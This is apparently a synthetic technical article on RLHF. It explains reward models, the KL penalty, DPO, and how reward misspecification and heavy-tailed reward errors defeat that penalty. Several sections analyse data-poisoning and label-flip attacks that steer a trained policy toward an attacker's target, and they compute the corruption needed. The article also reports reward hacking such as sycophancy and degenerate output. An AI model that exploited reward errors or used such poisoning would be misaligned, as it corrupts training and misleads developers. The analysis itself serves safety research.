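# Reward model misspecification and adversarial preference data in RLHF

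## From human comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, on people's judgments of its output. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. A developer fits a scoring function, called the reward model, to many such choices, and then trains the language model to write responses that score well. The method suits qualities that nobody knows how to express as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. However, the finished model depends on how honest and careful the people making the comparisons are. Mistaken or dishonest comparisons lead to errors in the scores, and training then pushes the model toward whatever scores highly.

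Early work on RLHF dealt mostly with simulated control tasks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and ChatGPT made it famous three years later. RLHF is now one part of the training that follows pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF dominates preference tuning, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

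### Comparisons and the reward model

A comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt x, two responses, and a label that records which response someone preferred. The label is relative, so both responses may be wrong and the preferred one only less bad. Developers ask for comparisons instead of absolute scores partly because people struggle to score consistently, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments.

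The responses usually come from the model being trained, which affects what the reward model can learn from comparing them. A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy μ, which is the model before preference training, gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If a developer draws 10,000 pairs from μ, about 8,180 will contain the same response twice and provide no information about preferences. Of the rest, about 1,620 will compare A with B, 180 will compare A with C, and 18 will compare B with C, so the reward model will have fewer than 200 comparisons from which to learn about C.

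To turn labels into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Almost all use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a reward r and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses to a prompt have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the scores differ by 1 and an 88% chance if they differ by 2. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary.

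The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between labelers as noise around one shared reward, which is a strong assumption about a group of people with different values. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that its labelers agreed only about 73% of the time. Two people who followed the Bradley–Terry model with the same rewards would agree that often if the rewards of the two responses typically differed by about 1.6.

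Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable, a procedure statisticians know as maximum likelihood. Write y⁺ for the preferred response in a comparison, y⁻ for the other, and ω for the parameters of the reward model. The developer minimizes

−Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + (λ/2)‖ω‖²,

where the sum runs over all comparisons. The second term is the weight penalty, with strength λ, and a tiny case shows why the theory wants it. Suppose the only parameter is the gap between the scores of C and A, and the only comparison favors C. Without the penalty the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite answer exists. With λ = 0.1 the best gap is about 1.6. Ten identical comparisons raise it to about 3.4. Ten times the data only doubles the gap, because a comparison that the reward model already predicts confidently adds little. Practitioners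 often guard against overfitting in a cruder way, by passing over the data just once.

### Training the policy

In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the policy π changes. The developer looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ μ),

where the expectation is over prompts from the training set and responses from π. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one prompt is the sum over responses of π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability on responses that μ makes rare. In the three-response example a policy that always answers A has a divergence of 0.11 from the reference policy. Always answering B gives 2.41, and always answering C gives 4.61.

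The strength β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of that distance. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have variance 1 on samples from the original model, and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. At β = 0.1, the penalty for moving all probability to C would be 0.46, less than half a standard deviation of reward. They included the penalty because it preserves variety in the responses and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which labelers had not been asked to judge.

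The usual way to carry out this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the policy a little at a time. The objective also has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to remove the separate reward model altogether. Their method, DPO, fits the policy to the comparisons in one step by minimizing

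−Σ log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/μ(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/μ(y⁻|x)] ).

This is the reward-fitting loss with β log(π/μ) in place of the reward. Training starts at π = μ, where both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. Suppose β = 1 and a comparison favors C over A. For the predicted preference to reach 88%, the odds of C against A must rise by a factor of about 7.4, from 1 in 90 to roughly 1 in 12. DPO doesn't sample from the model during training, so it needs much less compute.

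The β penalty applies to the distance between two policies, while the λ penalty applies to the size of the fitted parameters. In theoretical work on DPO, λ usually multiplies the squared distance between the policy's parameters and those of the reference policy. With either form of the λ penalty, the learner returns μ if it has no comparisons.

### Linear rewards and log-linear policies

A theorem about which data lead to which policy needs a reward model and a policy simple enough to solve for. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, use the two standard choices. A linear reward has the form r(x, y) = ω·φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of numbers, the features, that describes a prompt and response, and ω is a list of weights that training adjusts. A log-linear policy makes the probability of each response proportional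 to the exponential of a linear function of fixed features:

π(y|x) = exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) / Σ exp(θ·ψ(x, y′)), with the sum over all responses y′.

If responses A, B and C each have their own feature, any set of scores for them is a linear reward, and any policy that gives all three nonzero probability is log-linear.

Linear rewards resemble those used in practice, since a typical reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by a linear one that outputs a single number. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) accordingly takes φ to be the pretrained model with its last layer removed. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) tests models for which this gives between 3,072 and 5,120 features. With fixed features, the reward-fitting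 loss is convex, and with λ above zero it has exactly one minimum. A dataset then determines a single reward model, so the number of comparisons someone must corrupt is well defined.

This does not hold in real training, where developers normally adjust the features along with the last layer, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote about InstructGPT. Several reward functions may then fit the same data equally well, and Kusaka and colleagues point out that the one a developer gets can depend on the starting values and the training algorithm. The theory is even further from practice for policies, because a language model writes one token at a time. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of many token probabilities, each computed from features that change during training. Nika and colleagues leave open whether the attacks they analyze are feasible for general models.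 Their theorems hold exactly for a simplified learner, and only experiments can show how much carries over to a full network.

### Honest errors and planted ones

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the ordering of responses under the true objective. This is slightly too narrow under a KL penalty, because the policy also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. Misspecification is better defined, again without reference to intent, as any difference between the learned reward and the true one that changes which responses the policy favors.

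Much misspecification arises from labels given in good faith. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 labels mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers still preferred these summaries to human-written references in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. The reward model learned to favor copying, which its designers did not want.

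An April 2025 update to ChatGPT made it sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI said several changes may have combined to cause this, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

Careless annotators introduce a different kind of error. *Users as Annotators* (2025) models each user who compares responses as having a hidden level of attentiveness, and filters out the inattentive ones before training. Random mistakes do limited damage. If 10% of labels flip at random, a pair with a true reward gap of 2 appears to have a gap of 1.4, so the better response is still preferred more often. An attacker who chooses which labels to corrupt can do much more damage, because every error can push the learner in the same direction. Theoretical work studies how little corruption such an attacker needs to make the learner end up with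 a policy the attacker has chosen, called the target policy.

The effect of an attack depends on what the attacker can change. Nika and colleagues study added comparisons, where the attacker chooses the prompt, both responses and the label of each new entry. They assume the attacker can find a pair of responses with any desired difference in features, which is generous to the attacker. Kusaka and colleagues study label flips, where the attacker reverses labels on existing comparisons but cannot change the text. Flips are limited to pairs already in the dataset, but each one shifts the margin by two votes, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If nine of ten comparisons favor A over C, an attacker can produce a tie with four flips but would need eight added comparisons.

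Hired annotators are the obvious source of label flips. InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors found through Upwork and Scale AI, so with an even split one person would have supplied 2.5% of the labels. OpenAI screened them, but a dishonest label does not stand out when honest annotators disagree on a quarter of pairs. When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training, the reward model could already have learned from some of a poor worker's answers before anyone noticed. Annotators sometimes influence more than the labels. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert describes, labelers held the conversations themselves, so they also wrote the prompts.

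A data supplier is better placed to add comparisons because it can deliver prompts, responses and labels together. Lambert says a smaller contract is worth around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects buyers to discard more of the early batches for poor quality. This process gives buyers some chance to inspect the data. Whoever compiles a public preference dataset has the same opportunity as a supplier, but teams that download it often have no contract or trial batch.

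Users who rate answers write their own prompts and cast votes, but the model writes the responses, so users can't freely choose the text they rate. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, argue that a single user with no special access can change a model's behavior for everyone by prompting and voting. The risk exists only where developers train on such votes. Lambert notes that practice varies and that some applications use the votes only to evaluate models.

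## How the KL penalty fixes the optimal policy

Once a developer has fitted a reward model and chosen β, exactly one policy maximizes the penalized objective, and a short formula gives that policy. For any chosen policy, the same formula can be solved for the reward that would make it optimal. This shows how large an error in the reward must be before a bad policy becomes optimal.

### Deriving the optimum

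It is enough to solve the problem for a single prompt, as long as the policy can treat each prompt separately. The developer wants the probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/μ(y)].

Rafailov and colleagues rearrange this until only one KL divergence depends on π. Dividing by β does not change which policy is best, and it allows both terms to go under one sum:

Σ π(y) [ r(y)/β − log(π(y)/μ(y)) ].

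Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket equals −log[π(y) / (μ(y) exp(r(y)/β))]. The product μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) looks like a probability, but its values do not generally sum to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z, fixes that:

π\*(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ μ(y′) exp(r(y′)/β).

In terms of π\*, the original objective is

β [ log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*) ].

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore has a unique maximum at π = π\*.

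The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The odds between any two responses change by a factor of exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. For example, if responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and C has a reward of 1 while the others have 0, then C rises from 1% to 2.7% with β = 1 and to 99.6% with β = 0.1. A remains ten times as likely as B in both cases because their rewards are equal.

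If μ gives a response zero probability, then so does π\*, whatever the reward, because any positive probability would make the penalty infinite. This rarely matters for language models. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, they usually give every token nonzero probability, although the probability of a whole response can be extremely small.

When β = 0, the reference policy drops out of the objective, and the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. If several responses tie, any mixture of them is optimal. A tiny positive β breaks the tie, and as β shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to the top-scoring responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows this for rewards that are either 0 or 1. If A and C tied for first place, A would end up with about 99% of the probability and C with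 1%.

### From a policy back to a reward

Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/μ(y)] + β log Z.

Any policy π that gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy μ is optimal for some reward. The reward r(y) = β log[π(y)/μ(y)] + f makes π optimal, where f may depend on the prompt but not on the response. The optimal policy for this reward is proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/β), which equals π(y) exp(f/β). Normalizing removes the constant factor exp(f/β) and leaves π. The KL penalty therefore doesn't rule out any such policy, however harmful its responses.

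Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward. This does no harm, because rewards that differ only in the free term f, a function of the prompt, have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each group of such rewards has exactly one member of the form β log(π/μ), the one for which Z = 1.

A particular reward model may still be unable to represent the reward that would make a given policy optimal. Kusaka and colleagues therefore restrict an attacker's target to policies that are optimal under some reward the victim's model can represent. If a linear reward model has identical features for A and B, it must score them equally. A then stays ten times as likely as B, as it was under the reference policy, and no corruption of the labels can make them equally likely.

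DPO comes from putting this expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model. Computing Z would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z is the same in both, so it cancels:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( β log[π\*(y)/μ(y)] − β log[π\*(y′)/μ(y′)] ).

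The DPO loss comes from replacing π\* with the policy being trained and maximizing the probability of the recorded labels. In this loss, β log(π/μ) is the policy's implicit reward.

DPO training weights each comparison by the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the opposite label. A pair that the policy predicts correctly with 99% confidence has a weight of 0.01. If someone flips that label, the weight becomes 0.99. A false label on a pair the policy has learned well therefore strongly affects training at first. The weights cannot simply be removed, because when Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without them, the model could degenerate.

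### What the three-response target requires

Suppose someone wants to move the probabilities of responses A, B and C from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The odds of C against A must rise from 1 to 90 to 18 to 1, a factor of 1,620. The natural logarithm of 1,620 is 7.39, so the reward for C must exceed the reward for A by 7.39β. Similarly, C must outscore B by 5.09β, and B must outscore A by 2.30β. The Bradley–Terry model converts these gaps into the share of pairwise comparisons that each response would win.

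| β | Lead of C over A | C preferred to A | C preferred to B | B preferred to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.22 | 56% | 54% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.739 | 68% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 3.70 | 98% | 93% | 76% |
| 1 | 7.39 | 99.94% | 99.4% | 91% |

With β = 1, labelers would have to favor C over A almost unanimously. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' DPO experiments, a 68% majority is enough. Two labelers who each preferred C 68% of the time would agree with each other on only about 56% of pairs, so labels that support the target need not look unusual. The number of corrupted comparisons needed to create such a majority depends on the honest ones already in the dataset.

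These percentages apply when the reward keeps its original fitted scale. Rescaling it to have variance 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, changes what β means. If the original scores had a standard deviation of 2, then β = 0.1 after rescaling is equivalent to β = 0.2 before it, and the target would need an 81% majority for C over A.

A high β gives no protection when every comparison between A and C favors C and there is no weight penalty λ. The fitted reward gap between them then has no finite value, so the odds of C against A grow without limit at any β. Under DPO, these odds also grow without limit, because the policy itself is fitted to the comparisons.

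### A price on change

The KL penalty depends only on π and μ. The target policy has a divergence of 3.88 from the reference policy, so its penalty is 3.88β whether C is an excellent answer or a dangerous one.

Suppose β = 0.1 and corrupted labels have produced exactly the reward gaps required for the target. Moving the policy to the target raises the average learned reward by 0.65 and adds a KL penalty of 0.39, so the objective improves by 0.26. But if the true rewards are 0 for A and B and −1 for C, the average true reward falls from −0.01 to −0.90, a loss the objective does not measure.

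*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) makes the same point in general form. It takes the difference between the penalized objective under the learned reward and the one under the true reward. The KL terms are identical and cancel, which leaves the reward model's average error on the policy's own responses.

Raising β shrinks harmful and useful changes to the policy alike. If honest labelers prefer C to A 68% of the time, and the other pairs follow the β = 0.1 row of the table, then training with β = 1 raises C only from 1% to 2%. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) therefore describes the KL penalty as a last-resort hedge. The penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward by limiting how far the policy moves, but the policy still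 maximizes the same reward within that smaller region.

The protection this gives depends on the range of the scores. If all scores for a prompt lie within an interval of width R, no response can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under μ. With R = 1, that factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Even at β = 0.1, a response with a reference probability of one in a billion would still have a probability below 0.003%. If the scores are unbounded, there is no such ceiling, and heavy-tailed errors in the reward can make the penalty ineffective.

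The ceiling is also less reassuring because reward errors usually favor a trait shared by many responses, such as flattery or copied sentences, rather than one exact string of words. If every response with the trait receives a bonus b, the odds of seeing the trait grow by a factor of exp(b/β), however improbable each response is. A trait present in 1% of reference responses reaches 90% with a bonus of 6.8β. At β = 0.1, that bonus is 0.68, enough for a response with the trait to win 66% of comparisons against an otherwise equal response without it.

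This dependence on the starting frequency makes β hard to interpret by itself. Dymetman considers a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and asks which β makes 90% of answers correct. The required β is about 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. A developer who uses the same β with a different reference model may therefore change the policy's behavior by a very different amount.

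### Where real training departs from the formula

PPO learns only from the responses it samples, so it cannot reweight every possible response as the formula does. If C has a probability of 1%, a batch of 100 responses contains no C 37% of the time, and a response with a probability of one in a billion may never appear. Finite training can therefore miss a highly rewarded response. DPO lacks this accidental safeguard because it trains on whatever responses are in the dataset, including ones the reference policy would almost never generate.

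Rafailov and colleagues found that PPO can fall short of the optimum even when the reward is correct. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was trained directly on the classifier's reward. No policy can obtain more reward than the optimal policy at the same KL divergence, so PPO had not reached the optimum.

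A network may also be unable to represent π\*. Training then favors the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π\*) among those the network can represent, and that policy may be quite unlike π\*. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence earns a reward of 1 if its first and last tokens match, which 9 of the 27 possible sequences do. The policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot in general make the last token match the first. With β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, whereas the reference policy restricted to correct sequences would have given about 49% to the other six. With β = 0.1, a single sequence received 97%. A more flexible policy that could represent π\* exactly also collapsed when β was small, because of the path gradient ascent took.

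The penalty itself is another source of error. Computing the KL divergence exactly would again require a sum over all responses, so developers estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studied two common estimators. K1 averages log(π/μ) over sampled tokens, and K3 adds a correction that averages zero and reduces noise. Both give the right divergence on average, but training depends on the gradient, which depends on where the estimate enters the algorithm. When the responses come from the current policy, only subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient on average.

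K1 placed directly in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. K3 in the loss is the usual choice in GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. The K3 gradient reduces a divergence in the opposite direction, from μ to π, one token at a time. Training with K3 therefore does not optimize toward π\* as defined above.

Shah and colleagues tested these choices by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, and K1 in the loss was often unstable. K3 in the loss was stable but less accurate than K1 in the reward. With Qwen and β = 0.05, the average relative advantage of K1 in the reward was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. The rewards came from checking answers, so the experiment isolates the effect of the penalty's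 implementation but does not measure how well each version limits the effect of errors in a learned reward.

Some developers also clip the log ratio log(π/μ) so that rare extreme values do not dominate training. Values above a threshold τ count as τ, and values below −τ count as −τ. In the three-response example, the target policy makes C 90 times as likely as under μ, a log ratio of 4.5. If τ = 2, the penalty for each sampled C stops rising once C is 7.4 times as likely as under μ. With the same rewards that made 90% the optimal share for C, the clipped objective is highest when the policy always answers C, because clipping removes the part of the penalty that had kept A and B in use.

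More data does not correct this. Tang and colleagues bound the resulting change in the objective by β times the average amount that clipping removes, which does not depend on the sample size. A lower threshold reduces sampling noise but increases this bias. To balance the two, they recommend setting the threshold to clip a specific fraction of samples, which shrinks as the sample size grows. With four responses per prompt and 95% confidence, their rule clips about 4% of samples for 10,000 prompts and about 14% for 1,000. The rule minimizes an upper bound on the error, so it may not be the best choice for a particular model.

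### Training without a KL term

Some recent reasoning models are trained without a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues, whose method also omits it, cite two projects from 2025. Hu and colleagues improved reasoning with ordinary PPO and rule-based rewards. Yu and colleagues removed the KL term from a GRPO-style method, arguing that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better.

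The KL penalty is least useful when a program can check the answer, because there is less reward error to contain and the penalty mostly slows improvement. Shah and colleagues' results fit this view, since lower values of β gave higher accuracy in their stable mathematics runs. But they also found that the penalty can stabilize training, a benefit that has little to do with reward errors. When training used responses from older versions of the policy, as large-scale systems often do to save time, runs without a KL term could become unstable. A penalty with β = 0.005 stabilized them on an arithmetic puzzle task.

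Dropping the KL term is riskier when the reward is learned from human comparisons. At β = 0, a reward error matters only if it changes which response ranks first. If C wins 50.1% of its comparisons against both A and B, and the reward model reflects this, the optimal policy always answers C. Only small update steps and a limited training run then keep the model near its reference policy, because the objective no longer penalizes moving away from it.

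## When errors in the reward model defeat the KL penalty

Any learned reward r equals V + X, where V is the response's true utility and X is the reward model's error. X can be large even without an attacker. The KL penalty measures only distance from the reference policy, so it does not distinguish reward gained through X from reward gained through V. Whether V still improves depends on how large X gets on rare responses and on whether X is related to V.

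### True quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how V changes as a policy keeps improving on r. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with both kinds of model.

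The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score;
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b differ between the methods. The gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second. The best-of-n formula, derived from data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

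Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at a given KL divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. By contrast, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. Both findings can be true if the run without a penalty continued past its peak.

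The pattern also appears in newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language-model judges that write out a verdict on each pair. They rated policies trained with these judges by their pairwise wins, as in chess, with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge deciding each comparison. A policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before answering peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460.

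In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of test pairs, but judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, a reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will hold up under optimization, because the policy moves toward responses that the reward model overrates.

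### What a rare, enormous error costs

The tail of a reward distribution is the probability that a response drawn from the reference policy μ scores above a high threshold t. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential as t grows. Power-law tails such as 1/t² are heavy, while the tails of the normal and exponential distributions are light.

Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². Rewards above one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this to 0.00001 adds at least 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence is about

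0.00001 × [log(0.00001/10⁻¹²) − 1] ≈ 0.00015 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.000015. The cost falls further at higher thresholds. Giving a probability of 10⁻⁸ to rewards above one billion also adds at least 10, for about 0.0000002 nats.

With an exponential tail, where the reward exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the same strategy requires a large KL divergence. To raise the mean reward by 10 using rewards near 1,000, the policy must give them a probability of 0.01. Their probability under μ is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the KL divergence is about 10 nats. Using rewards near one million also takes about 10 nats. The policy can reduce this to a minimum of 7.6 nats by favoring moderately high rewards as well. If the reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum is 50 nats.

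*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves in general that if the reward has a heavy tail under μ, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. The proof raises the probability of rewards above t to roughly M/t, as in the example, and lets t grow. If the tail is light, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain in reward shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

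The result also applies to language models, because the reward depends only on the finished text and any distribution over finished texts corresponds to some rule for choosing tokens one at a time.

If V has a light tail but X makes the tail of r heavy, the two results together imply that some policies reach arbitrarily high learned reward at almost no KL divergence. Because these policies stay so close to μ, their true utility is no better than that of μ. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here "catastrophic" means that training brings no real benefit. The model does not necessarily become worse than the one it started from, although the theorem does not rule this out if very bad responses have a heavy tail of their own.

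### Why independence matters

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if errors have light tails and are independent of the true utility V, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average V grows without limit as β falls toward zero.

The optimal policy multiplies the base policy's probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). When the reward r is the sum of true utility V and error X, this factor splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If X and V are independent under the base policy, the second factor changes the distribution of X but not that of V, so the average V is the same as if the developer had trained on true utility with the same β. For example, if V and X are both normal with variance 1 and β = 0.5, average utility rises by 2 with or without the error. But the KL divergence is 4 nats instead of 2, because half of it comes from optimizing the error.

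The formula works only if the average of exp(r/β) under μ is finite. With a heavy tail, this average is infinite for every β, so there is no optimal policy. With the exponential tail above, it is infinite when β is 1 or less. The theorem's result for very small β therefore requires tails thinner than exponential, such as normal tails.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. As β falls, the average V under the optimal policy changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance of V and r under that policy. With independent error, this covariance is the variance of V, which is never negative. Independent error can therefore waste KL divergence, but it cannot make the optimal policy's true utility decline, so it does not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Gao and colleagues also ruled out this explanation for normal or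 small bounded noise. They attribute the decline mainly to a proxy that extrapolates badly. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

An error that averages zero at every level of quality can still defeat the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly all the very high scores then belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors. At β = 0.1, a perfect reward model would raise average utility to 10, but this one raises it only to about 0.9. The paper applies the example to a developer who keeps only responses above a rising reward threshold, and gives the limiting utility as 0. The correct limit is 1, because mediocre responses with higher V need less error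 to clear the threshold, but utility still stops growing.

A reward model with light tails is therefore not necessarily safe to optimize. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works.

### Whether training finds the bad policies

The heavy-tail theorem proves that certain policies exist, but a training run may never reach them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow during training, which leaves room for V to improve. PPO may also never sample the responses those policies rely on. If these responses have a total probability of 10⁻¹², ten million samples from μ have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one.

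A real model's reward also has a maximum, because a limit on length leaves finitely many possible responses. An optimal policy therefore exists, and if the error is independent of V, that policy improves V. But the improvement may add little to the objective, so training may not find it. Suppose V is normal with variance 1, X can reach one million, and β = 1. A policy that exploits X fully and ignores V scores only 0.5 below the best possible objective, which is nearly a million.

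Training can reach such behavior when the reward rises steadily along the way. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with PPO. They added an artificial heavy-tailed error to the reward, based on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many "the"s. Later the word dominated its output, and the learned reward passed one billion. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

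They expect more trouble when developers hold the KL divergence near a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues did, than when β stays constant. Once the policy has used up this KL budget, it can still increase reward by making rare errors more extreme, and it can free some of the budget by giving up quality elsewhere.

Best-of-n sampling shows a similar split between light and heavy tails. In simulations with n up to 65,536, Kwa and colleagues drew V and X independently, in most cases giving V twice the standard deviation of X. With normal errors, the utility of the chosen response kept rising with n. With lognormal or Student-t errors, which have heavy tails, utility usually began to fall once n passed a few hundred or a few thousand. With errors from the even heavier-tailed Lévy distribution, selection hardly improved utility.

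### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, each 1,024 tokens long. The Pythia rewards looked approximately normal. The Starling rewards were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat, and those rewards looked approximately normal. This test is the most relevant, because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

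Sampling reveals little about extremely rare responses, so they also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, not far above ordinary text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a small part of the space, so it cannot rule out better exploits.

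These results suggest light tails, but they cover only two small reward models from 2023. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, write that widely used open reward models still often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also tested a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, against an attack that trains a policy to find nonsensical text with high scores. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal. Those rewards came from a policy trained to exploit the reward model, whereas the theorems concern the tail under the reference policy. The experiment shows that large errors exist and that training can find them, but not that the reference policy produces them often enough for a trained policy to exploit them while keeping the KL divergence small.

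### A penalty that costs more for rare extremes

The simplest remedy for a heavy tail is to cap the reward. This works when extreme scores are mostly error, but the cap can itself misspecify the reward when true values vary enormously. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would lose its incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

Zhang and colleagues change the penalty instead. They replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

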